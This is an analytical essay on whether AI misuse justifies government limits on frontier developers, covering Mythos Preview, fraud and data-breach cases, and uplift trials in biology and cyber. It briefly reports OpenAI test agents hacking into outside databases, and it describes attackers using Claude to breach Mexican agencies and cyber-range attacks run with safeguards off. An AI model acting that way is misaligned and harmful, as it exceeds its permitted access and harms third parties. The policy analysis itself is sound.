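# Whether people's inability to protect themselves from AI misuse justifies restricting frontier developers

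## The argument and the five claims it depends on

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Models that can write software or reason about biology can also help someone shut down a hospital's computers or build a pathogen, and most of the people who would suffer from such an attack can do very little to prevent it. Some conclude that governments should limit what frontier developers may train or release. Others think the developers are the wrong target, or that milder measures would be enough.

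Anthropic faced a version of this question in April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. The company reports that it discussed the model with US officials. But Anthropic made the decision itself, as Julie Guirado, who directs the Center for Humane Technology, complained in the magazine Persuasion (2026). Someone whose hospital used the affected software had no say in the decision and could not have repaired a flaw that even the software's makers did not know about.

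The argument for restricting developers generalises from cases like this one. It consists of five claims:

1. People cannot adequately protect themselves against the misuse of frontier AI.
2. Frontier developers add materially to the danger, because the capabilities they create reach malicious actors.
3. The people exposed have a claim to protection, and that claim falls on the developers or on the state.
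4. No milder check on developers is enough.
5. A restriction would reduce the danger by enough to justify its cost.

If all five are true, a government has good reason to restrict frontier developers. If any one is false, this argument gives it none.

Misuse here means the deliberate use of an AI system to harm others. It excludes accidents and damage that nobody asked for, such as when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into outside databases in the 2026 Hugging Face incident. Two sceptics of AI doom, writing in the Breakthrough Journal, argue that alarm over such agents has distracted from the more obvious danger of what people will do with the tools. One can accept all five claims without taking a view on whether AI might escape human control.

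### Why the argument needs all five

If claim 1 were false and people could protect themselves by installing an update, the sensible policy would be to tell them about it.

Claim 2 is needed because a company should not be held responsible for a danger that would exist without it. An attacker gains nothing from a frontier model if they can do as much damage with older tools or with an equally good open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Developers normally build in safeguards, such as refusal training or filters, to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Anderljung and Hazell point out in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that once a developer has published the parameters, it is hard to prevent users from removing these safeguards, and the developer cannot take the release back.

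Claim 2 also depends on whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders, which is known as the offence-defence balance. A model that finds software flaws can help either side, and Anthropic argues that the skills that make Mythos Preview dangerous also make it valuable for fixing flaws. But the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, observe that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt a new tool. A tool that favours defenders in the long run may therefore favour attackers while organisations such as hospitals are still adopting it.

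Claim 3 is a moral claim. A person's helplessness does not settle who owes them help. The attacker is to blame for the attack, and Kapoor and Narayanan object that limits on releases burden companies for someone else's misuse of their tools. Defenders of the argument have to explain why a developer, or the state, owes anything to third parties, meaning people exposed to the harm who neither built nor used the system.

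The last two claims concern the remedy. The fourth is that no milder measure would protect people just as well. If one would, the restriction is excessive. The fifth is that the restriction would stop enough misuse without stopping too much legitimate work, which it may not do even where nothing milder works.

Anderljung and Hazell, writing when deepfakes and phishing were the more pressing worries, reached a similar pair of conditions by dividing misuse into three stages: someone gains a harmful capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces the consequences. Measures at the first stage are the bluntest, since they take the capability away from honest users too. In their view, such measures are most warranted when the potential harm is especially large, when action at the later stages achieves little by itself, and when the limit can be narrow. The second condition is close to claim 4, and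 the other two are ways of meeting claim 5. But their analysis covers companies' own access rules as well as government limits, so someone could accept all of it and still reject a binding restriction.

### The four usual replies, and what counts as a restriction

Opponents of restriction usually trust either public pressure, market competition, access controls or regulation to keep developers in check. In doing so they reject claim 4, that no milder check is enough, but some of these checks are also relevant to other claims.

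People who trust public pressure expect customers, employees and voters to make a reckless company change course. This partly answers claim 1, because people who cannot protect themselves individually might be able to do so together. People who trust competition expect buyers to leave a careless company for a careful one. Opponents can also use competition against claim 5, arguing that holding back one company achieves little if a rival will offer the same capability a few months later. Guirado draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. She thinks developers take risks because each assumes that another will build the model if it does not.

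Access controls limit who may use a capability and for what, such as through identity checks, programmes for vetted users and filters on requests. They are a reply first to claim 2 and then to claim 4, because if they work, the capability exists but malicious actors never get it.

Regulation is hard to classify because some regulations are restrictions and others are alternatives to restriction. A restriction is a binding limit on what a developer may train or release, including a temporary one such as a compulsory waiting period. A duty to test, report or pay damages is not a restriction, however strict the law, because the company still decides whether to release the model. A law that requires independent testing before release could be either. If the company only has to publish the results, the law is a milder check, and its supporters can use it to deny claim 4. If a regulator can forbid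 the release of a model that fails, the law is a restriction, and its supporters have accepted the argument's conclusion.

Current proposals fall on both sides of this line. Guirado asks for mandatory independent testing, public reporting of risks, protection for whistleblowers and liability for foreseeable harm. None of these would by itself stop a release. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, starts from laws that already apply to AI companies, such as product liability and consumer protection. She also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest firms. A break-up would change ownership without settling what the resulting companies may release. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, does call for a restriction, in the form of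 a licensing system with legal authority to halt dangerous activity before it causes harm.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The general argument predates the models now in dispute. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

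Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and Bostrom regards that as luck. He hypothesises that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, there is no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or global GDP falling by more than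 half for over a decade.

The argument depends on the size of the world's population. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment. In a world of eight billion that is over 8,000 people, so it hardly matters that nearly everyone else is harmless. How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would be destroyed within a few years. By that reasoning, the case for restriction is stronger for biological misuse than for cyber misuse, because many more people would have to be capable of software attacks before those attacks did comparable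 harm.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Restriction is only one of four ways he lists of making a vulnerable world safe; the others are changing people's motives, much more effective policing and stronger global governance. He considers a general halt to technology both unrealistic and ruinous. In his thought experiment, even a ban on nuclear physics fails, because physicists shut out of their field work out why, someone publishes the secret, and scientists abroad find it independently. People in that world cannot protect themselves (claim 1) and no milder check would save them (claim 4), but claim 5 fails because the ban does not work.

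Bostrom defends the narrower claim that we should slow down dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, so that defences arrive first or soon afterwards. He thinks a little extra time is worth having even if every invention is inevitable. One of his examples is to have a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA to order instead of selling synthesis machines to anyone. A frontier developer that runs its model on its own servers and keeps the parameters private is in much the same position as those companies.

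The forum essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* applies this reasoning to AI. Its premises are that AI can help design cheap, very lethal weapons and that the software for doing so will keep getting cheaper. It concludes that the spread of powerful AI would quickly enable many people to cause mass destruction. This supports claims 1 and 2 but does not settle who owes protection to whom or whether a restriction would work.

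The five claims concern only the danger that weak actors will gain destructive power. A separate danger is that strong actors, such as governments or the AI companies themselves, will use AI to gain control over everyone else. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), distinguishes between small actors who might obtain biological and cyber weapons and large ones who might establish totalitarian rule. The two dangers need different remedies, since a filter that refuses a terrorist's request does not constrain a government or a chief executive with full authority over the model. The danger from strong actors matters under claim 5 as a possible harm of restriction, because a restriction gives somebody power over who may use AI.

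### Who argues each side in 2026

Those who want to restrict developers, or at least supervise them, focus mostly on claim 4. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suspects that the model is less dangerous than Anthropic suggests, but he still wants government oversight. He argues that outsiders cannot tell a real warning from an advertisement, and that without oversight the public depends on the restraint of individual chief executives, some of whom he does not trust. This is a good reason for independent testing but a weaker one for limiting release, because the tests might confirm his suspicion.

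A more direct argument for acting in advance, published in Common Dreams, is that insurance, bonds and compensation funds only work if someone can pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody can pay for a catastrophe, so only rules that apply beforehand will work. That seems right for an engineered pandemic, but the argument is weaker for an attack that closes one company's website for a week. It also doesn't show, in either case, that a licence would keep the capability away from attackers.

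In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is a normal technology. AI models can develop dangerous abilities that their developers did not foresee, and Kapoor and Narayanan read him as arguing that this justifies rules that keep some products off the market. They complain that he does not specify the rules.

Not all the developers oppose this argument. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that AI is moving much faster than political institutions. Khan is unimpressed because, in her account, his proposals would let the companies police themselves and exempt them from antitrust law so that they can slow down together.

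Kapoor and Narayanan make the fullest case against restriction. They think a government measure needs more justification to the extent that it anticipates harm that has not yet happened, burdens people not directly responsible, or bypasses the normal democratic process. Limits on what AI companies may release have at least the first two features. Their main practical objection concerns claim 5. Controls on nuclear weapons could work because enriched uranium is scarce, but the techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation for longer than that would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps online access too, and they expect the government's demands to grow with each new model.

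They also point out that the US government once imposed export controls on encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Courts and the executive branch later reversed course, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The precedent is a useful warning about overreach, but encryption is mainly defensive, and a model that writes working attacks is less clearly so.

Other opponents worry about who would hold power over AI. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that access limits concentrate control in a few companies and US agencies. It also suggests that the White House's June 2026 export controls on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, may be a case of political leverage over industry. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan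 Londono warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers constitutionally protected expression.

Kapoor and Narayanan and the Stimson Center both prefer resilience to restriction, meaning the capacity of a system to withstand harm and recover from it. In practice this would mean repairing software flaws faster, testing the security of schools and power grids, and improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help wherever an attack comes from. Private individuals mostly cannot carry them out, so the measures do not refute claim 1, but they do count under claim 4 as an alternative to restriction.

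The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. The Stimson Center grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limited access might help in the short run. They also admit that resilience requires Congress to find money and federal agencies to work together, which the US government does not do well. The Stimson Center notes that the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. If governments do not pay for resilience, it does not yet limit misuse, and the objection does not refute claim 4.

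## Checking what people can do to protect themselves

Whether claim 1 is true depends on the harm. People can hang up on a fraudster, but they can do very little about a power cut. Four questions help to tell such cases apart:

1. Can the person see the threat?
2. Is there a protective measure they can afford?
3. Does the measure work if other people do nothing?
4. Does it work in time?

If the answer to the first question is "no", people may still be able to protect themselves, because some measures work even when the person has no warning. A seat belt, for example, protects a driver who never sees the other car. But if the answer to any of the other three questions is "no", the person has to rely on somebody else.

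The test assumes the attack happens. Claim 2 covers how likely an attack is and how much frontier AI adds to that likelihood.

| Harm | Can they see it? | Affordable measure? | Works if others do nothing? | Works in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone and impersonation fraud | Often not | Yes, calling back | Yes | Yes, if they think of it |
| Theft of data held by others | No | Only against later fraud | Partly | Not against the theft |
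| Attacks on hospitals, power or payments | Only when the service fails | Household supplies | Partly | Only for short outages |
| Engineered pandemic | Not at first | Respirators, but rarely long isolation | Partly | Respirators yes, vaccines no |

### Voice-clone and impersonation fraud

In impersonation fraud, a criminal poses as a relative, a bank or a government office and persuades the victim to send money. Some now use voice clones, which are synthetic copies of a real person's voice, to make calls that seem to come from a family member in distress.

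Most people cannot reliably tell synthetic speech from real speech. In *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 people listened to both kinds and recognised the synthetic clips 73 per cent of the time. Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners recognised clones as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time, which is not much better than guessing. They also judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. The two studies set different tasks, so the lower figure does not prove that clones have improved. The volunteers could listen calmly for fakes, which a parent who hears a child crying on the phone probably cannot do.

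However, people can protect themselves without hearing the difference. They can hang up and ring the relative or the bank on a number they already have, or agree on a family password in advance. These precautions cost nothing, work even if nobody else takes any, and work before any money moves. Claim 1 is weaker for this harm than for the other three.

Many people still lose money to fraud. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received 3 million fraud reports in 2025. Consumers reported losing $15.9 billion, up from just over $12 billion the year before. Impostors took $3.5 billion of that, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025*.

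Most of this fraud may not involve AI. The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its report for 2025, and KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. Those losses are about 4 per cent of the nearly $21 billion lost to all internet crime reported to the FBI that year, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

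Both agencies' figures are too low. An FTC official cited in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* regards reported losses as just a fraction of actual ones, and a victim who never realises a voice was synthetic will not report the fraud as an AI scam. The figures also count only frauds that worked, so we cannot tell from them how often somebody hung up, rang back and lost nothing.

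Calling back doesn't work equally well for everyone. Americans over 60 reported about $7.7 billion of the losses to the FBI, up 37 per cent in a year, and AARP, an American organisation for older people, puts their share of the AI-related losses at $352 million. Some of the costliest scams begin with a fake security alert that appears to be from the victim's bank. The victim moves their savings, believing this will protect them, and needs someone else to step in. Consumers reported losing more in total through bank payments than through any other payment method. A bank that held back an unusual transfer could still stop the fraud after the customer had fallen for it.

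### Theft of personal data held by others

People can choose strong passwords for their own accounts, but much of the information a criminal would need to impersonate them is in government and company databases. The breach of nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 is a good case for testing what people can do to protect themselves.

The Straits Times reports in *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* that an attacker using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compromised some 400 million tax, civil registry, vehicle, patient and electoral records. That total comes from a report by the security company Check Point, according to Singapore Law Watch. Gambit Security, which discovered the breach, published a more detailed breakdown that includes 195 million identities and tax records, 15.5 million vehicle records and nearly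 6 million property records, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. These are counts of records rather than people. Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants, so the tax files presumably include companies, duplicates or people who have died.

Some of the agencies, including the state of Jalisco, deny that they were breached. The tax authority told Bloomberg that it had found no evidence of a breach in its access logs, and the electoral institute had identified no unauthorised access, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026). An ordinary taxpayer has no way to find out who is right, and both sides have a motive. The agencies would prefer not to have lost the data, and Gambit had a reason to want attention, since it released its findings together with the news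 that it had raised $61 million.

If Gambit is right, the people in those records could not have stayed out of them. Mexico issues a national identity number, the CURP, to every citizen and legal resident, as Mexico News Daily explains in *What is Mexico's new biometric CURP and is it obligatory?* Under the data-protection law for public bodies, the *Ley General de Protección de Datos Personales en Posesión de Sujetos Obligados* (published by the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house of Congress), an agency does not need a person's consent if another law provides for the processing, or if it needs the data to carry out legal obligations between them. People may ask an agency to delete their data, but a tax authority is unlikely to delete the records of someone who still has to pay tax.

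They would not have known in time either. The law requires an agency to tell people without delay about a breach that significantly affects their rights, and to recommend ways they can protect themselves. But this duty begins only when the agency has confirmed the breach, so an agency that finds no evidence of one doesn't have to notify anyone. Even a prompt notice would have arrived after the thief had copied the records.

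The remaining option is to limit the consequences. UpGuard's *Multiple Mexican Government Agencies Data Breach* lists names, addresses, tax numbers and CURPs among the stolen data and tells people to stay alert and secure their accounts. This advice is sensible, since someone who knows their tax number was stolen may be more suspicious of a caller who quotes it. But a tax number is harder to change than a password, and Gambit does not know what the thief did with the identities, if anything, so taxpayers would have to stay alert for years without knowing whether they were in danger.

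Only the agencies could have prevented the theft, and the same law requires them to maintain security measures suited to the sensitivity of the records they hold. The people whose records these are depend on somebody to enforce that duty, but Mexico has abolished INAI, the independent authority that supervised data protection. Guzmán García (2025), in *Retos en la garantía de derechos humanos*, examined how the reform would affect institutional independence and the protection of rights.

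### Attacks on hospitals, power or payments

Many people can afford to keep a torch, some cash, a few days' food and water and a spare supply of medicine at home. These supplies are enough for a short power cut or a weekend when bank cards stop working, and they help a household whether or not its neighbours have prepared.

Personal precautions do not help a patient whose hospital cannot get a blood test. In June 2024, before any of today's frontier models existed, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that analyses blood samples for London hospitals. NHS England counted more than 10,000 postponed outpatient appointments at the two worst-affected hospital groups. The patients could not have inspected Synnovis's computers, and most had probably never heard of the company.

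The Straits Times reports that a Chinese-speaking group used Claude to target about 50 organisations, some of which run critical infrastructure, and found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in network equipment within a month. Even when a manufacturer has published a fix, organisations often haven't installed it, and their customers can't do anything about that.

The Mexican breach might have ended as an attack of this sort. Gambit's chief strategy officer claimed the attackers had enough access to delete all the data and leave the systems unrecoverable. Although they did not do so, he still expected recovery to take weeks to months. Gambit sells security, so he may be exaggerating. But if an attack closed hospitals or payment systems for that long, household supplies would run out well before service returned.

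### An engineered pandemic

Turning a chatbot's answers into a working biological weapon still takes specialised expertise and laboratory work, according to a 2025 RAND report that The Straits Times cites. If someone built one, people could try to protect themselves by staying at home, wearing a respirator or getting vaccinated.

Respirators, which are tight-fitting masks that filter out fine particles, do best on the four questions. They are cheap, people can buy them before an outbreak, and they work against any airborne pathogen, including one that nobody has identified. But they protect the wearer much better if the infected person wears one too. In *An Upper Bound on One-to-One Exposure to Infectious Human Respiratory Particles*, Bagheri, Thiede and colleagues (2021) modelled an infected person speaking for an hour to a healthy person 1.5 metres away. The risk of catching Covid-19 was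 at most about 20 per cent if only the healthy person wore a respirator, and at most 0.4 per cent if both wore well-fitting ones. These are worst-case estimates for one virus, and an engineered pathogen could be more infectious.

People also have to know when to put a respirator on. People with Covid-19 could infect others before they had any symptoms, so the first cases in a town might go unnoticed. Hardly anyone can wear a respirator while eating with their family.

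Staying at home requires less equipment but more money. Someone with savings and a remote job might isolate for months, but a nurse or a lorry driver could not. People who isolate depend on workers like these for food and medical care, so not everyone can isolate at once.

Nobody can vaccinate themselves against a new disease. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the genome of the virus, far faster than for any earlier vaccine, and most of the world waited longer for a dose. Until a vaccine is available to them, individuals must answer "no" to question 4, however much they are willing to pay. In Bostrom's scenario, where a single release kills billions, that delay could decide whether civilisation survives.

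### What society can do that individuals cannot

Individuals can protect themselves well against voice-clone fraud but only weakly against the other three harms. Nearly all the effective protection against those three is collective. For example, a government can secure its databases, a hospital can keep a second supplier for blood tests, and a health service can store respirators for its staff.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a useful way to sort measures against AI misuse, based on a chain of five steps: a developer creates a capability, the capability becomes available to various people, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions on developers act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the last three, reducing the damage without changing which capabilities exist or who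 has them.

Adaptation can take three forms:

- **Avoidance** makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive.
- **Defence** reduces the chance that the use leads to harm.
- **Remedy** reduces the damage after the initial harm has happened.

A criminal might use AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, hoping to get at its secrets. The company can practise avoidance by making staff contact details harder to find, so that the criminal has fewer people to write to. If the emails arrive anyway, its defences include staff who have learned to recognise them and a rule that only a few people may open the most sensitive files. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest planting false documents among the real ones, so that a successful thief cannot trust what they have stolen. This counts as a remedy, although the company has to do it beforehand.

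For attacks on critical infrastructure, their examples of avoidance are international agreements to prosecute attackers and better detection of intruders. Defence includes using AI to find and repair flaws, and sharing information about attacks. Their remedies include compensation, backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. Remedies matter most to people who cannot prevent the attack, such as a hospital patient who needs a ventilator to keep running.

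The same approach works for the Mexican breach. Prosecuting such thieves more reliably might deter some of them, and better security at the agencies might have stopped this one. Nobody can get the stolen records back, but banks and government offices could make them much less valuable by refusing to accept a tax number or CURP as proof of identity. A taxpayer could ask for any of these measures but could not carry them out.

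Bernardi and colleagues offer their list of measures as an aid to brainstorming and do not claim that any particular one would work well. The list is therefore evidence that society has options, but not that those options are adequate. They want adaptation as well as limits on AI, because they expect controlling capabilities to become less feasible as training becomes affordable to more people. They also recommend that companies release frontier systems in stages to give everyone else more time to adapt, so someone who favours restriction could accept their whole position.

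The harder problem is whether institutions will do what they can. Bernardi and colleagues describe a resilient society as one that can repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked. They point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. AI is developing much faster than that. They also warn that some damage may be irreversible.

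So claim 1 is true of most individuals for three of the four harms, but in a weaker sense than "defenceless" suggests. People depend on hospitals, banks and governments that may or may not protect them. This dependence supports the argument for restricting developers only if those institutions are unlikely to act in time, or if their defences would fail anyway.

### Whether defence keeps pace with attack

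Some people doubt that AI will make defence harder. They argue that the offence-defence balance has hardly moved through several technological revolutions, so anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million since the 1970s, and criminals can now afford far more powerful computers than governments had then, yet cyberattacks have not overwhelmed the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by a factor of about a million without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Deaths in war, as a share of population, show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords to aircraft.

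One proposed explanation for the stability is that attackers also need to defend themselves. An invading army has to hold the territory it takes, and hackers need to secure their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore creates problems for the attackers too.

Critics reply that the past is a poor guide, especially when measured by war deaths. Governments decide whether to fight partly by looking at the weapons on both sides, so a technology could greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders without changing how many people die. The balance has also shifted in well-known cases. Castles favoured defenders until cannon could break the walls, and machine guns and barbed wire favoured them again in the First World War until tanks helped the attackers.

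The critics' best point is about lone attackers. Fast-firing guns and explosives have greatly increased the number of people one person can kill, whatever they did to the balance between states. The explanation for stability also fails for lone attackers, because a state that releases a pathogen has its own population to protect, while someone willing to die has almost nothing to defend. The danger in claim 1 comes mainly from such people and from small groups, so the record of wars between states is weak evidence about it.

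The cyber record is more relevant, but the stability cost money. US military spending on cybersecurity rose by about 4 per cent a year between 1980 and 2020. If defence kept up because defenders kept paying, the record is a reason to expect that society can cope with AI, but not that it will do so without effort.

There may also be no single balance between attack and defence. One way to measure the balance is to divide what an attacker must spend to succeed by what the defender must spend to stop them. A ratio above one favours the defender. The ratio depends on who is attacking whom, and why. For a large bank with its own security team, it might be well above one against a criminal who wants money, while for a small hospital it might be below one against somebody who only wants to cause damage. An AI model that finds software flaws could make the bank safer and the hospital more vulnerable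 in the same year.

One reason to treat cyber and biology separately is that software defenders can copy a repair to millions of machines at almost no cost. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, offered to approved security professionals, found unknown flaws in the engine behind Google Chrome, which Google then fixed. Bernardi and colleagues think the balance could shift towards defenders if they have frontier systems that repair flaws faster than widely available systems can exploit them. That depends on defenders getting the better tools first and on organisations installing the repairs, which is why some people want to give defensive AI to everyone.

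Human bodies can't be patched remotely like software. Amodei thinks attackers have an advantage over defenders in biology, because a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to reach huge numbers of people quickly. He thinks better technology might eventually favour the defenders. AI could speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to test, manufacture and administer the vaccine.

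Defenders have one advantage in biology because some protection works before anyone has identified the pathogen, including respirators and equipment that cleans the air in schools and offices. These help only if they are in place before an outbreak. Individuals can buy their own respirators, but a government would probably have to buy enough for the nurses and lorry drivers everyone else depends on.

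## Estimating how much frontier developers add to the danger

Testing claim 2, that frontier developers add materially to the danger, means estimating marginal risk, which is the danger that a given model or developer adds to what would exist without it. This takes three comparisons:

1. **Existing tools:** how much more likely is an attacker to succeed with the model than with search engines, textbooks and older software? This ratio is the model's uplift.
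2. **Rival models:** could the attacker get the same help from another company?
3. **Later open-weight models:** how soon will anyone be able to download something equally capable?

Each comparison supplies one term in a simple formula for the risk that a restriction would avert:

averted risk = baseline risk × (uplift − 1) × share of attackers without a substitute × delay in years

The baseline is the yearly probability of an attack without the model. A model that doubles an attacker's chance of success has an uplift of 2. A useless model has an uplift of 1, which makes the product zero. Attackers who can switch to a rival model lose nothing when a government restricts this one. The others only have to wait until an open-weight model catches up. The formula assumes the restriction works perfectly while it lasts.

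### Biology: a laboratory trial with novices

The largest public experiment on uplift in biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Of these participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous questions, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without them.

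The tasks used a harmless virus to imitate reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core series of tasks was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For the DNA work, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

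Nine completions are too few to show that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they got, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. The model estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might also have made them less likely to succeed, although the model gave an 85.5 per cent probability that it helped.

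The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. But the researchers registered their main analysis in advance, and the people who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

The participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and developers have since released more capable ones. The trial can show that models of that generation gave beginners modest help at most with typical tasks, but not what a beginner could do with a 2026 model, with more practice at questioning it, or with software that automates laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. They also did not test trained biologists, who may gain more because they can tell when an answer is wrong.

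Results from tests of knowledge are more alarming. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that models outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory problems. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement of that report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that AI is helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously out of reach. This is hard to reconcile with the trial unless AI helps only with some kinds of work, or only helps people who know what to ask.

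Developers' own assessments have the same weakness. Hong and colleagues cite 2026 assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic as part of the evidence that models do well on knowledge tests, but caution that such results may overstate how much the models help in a physical laboratory. A developer can show that its model outscores virologists on an exam without knowing whether a novice could use the answers.

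A much-repeated demonstration is even weaker evidence. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought White House officials a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if someone assembled them properly. He said a chatbot had given him the recipe, and a RAND commentary uses the story to argue that the barriers to engineering a pandemic have fallen. But Casagrande was not a novice, and the story includes no comparison with what he could have found without the chatbot. Assembling the ingredients properly is also the kind of work that most of the trial's participants could not finish.

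For biology, then, the evidence from mid-2025 models gives claim 2 modest and uncertain support. Later models may well be more useful to an attacker, but nobody has run a comparable public trial of them.

### Cyber: simulated networks and real attacks

A language model can carry out a cyberattack itself, although it cannot do physical lab work. AISI tests this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses that the model must find and exploit in sequence. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a company across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

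In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed this attack in six out of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three out of ten attempts. Neither test had active defenders or penalized the attacker for setting off alarms.

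AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with modern security software and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168 and the median time at 15.4 hours.

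AISI cautioned that it had disabled the models' safeguards, that nobody was watching the network for intruders, and that one important Windows protection was off. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

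Even a perfect test of this kind would measure capability, but claim 2 depends on uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker. AISI did not measure that. A skilled criminal team might have broken into the same network without AI, and for them the model mainly saves money and time. For someone who cannot program, the same $168 could pay for a successful attack they could not otherwise carry out. Mass fraudsters and vengeful amateurs probably gain proportionally more from such a model than an intelligence service does.

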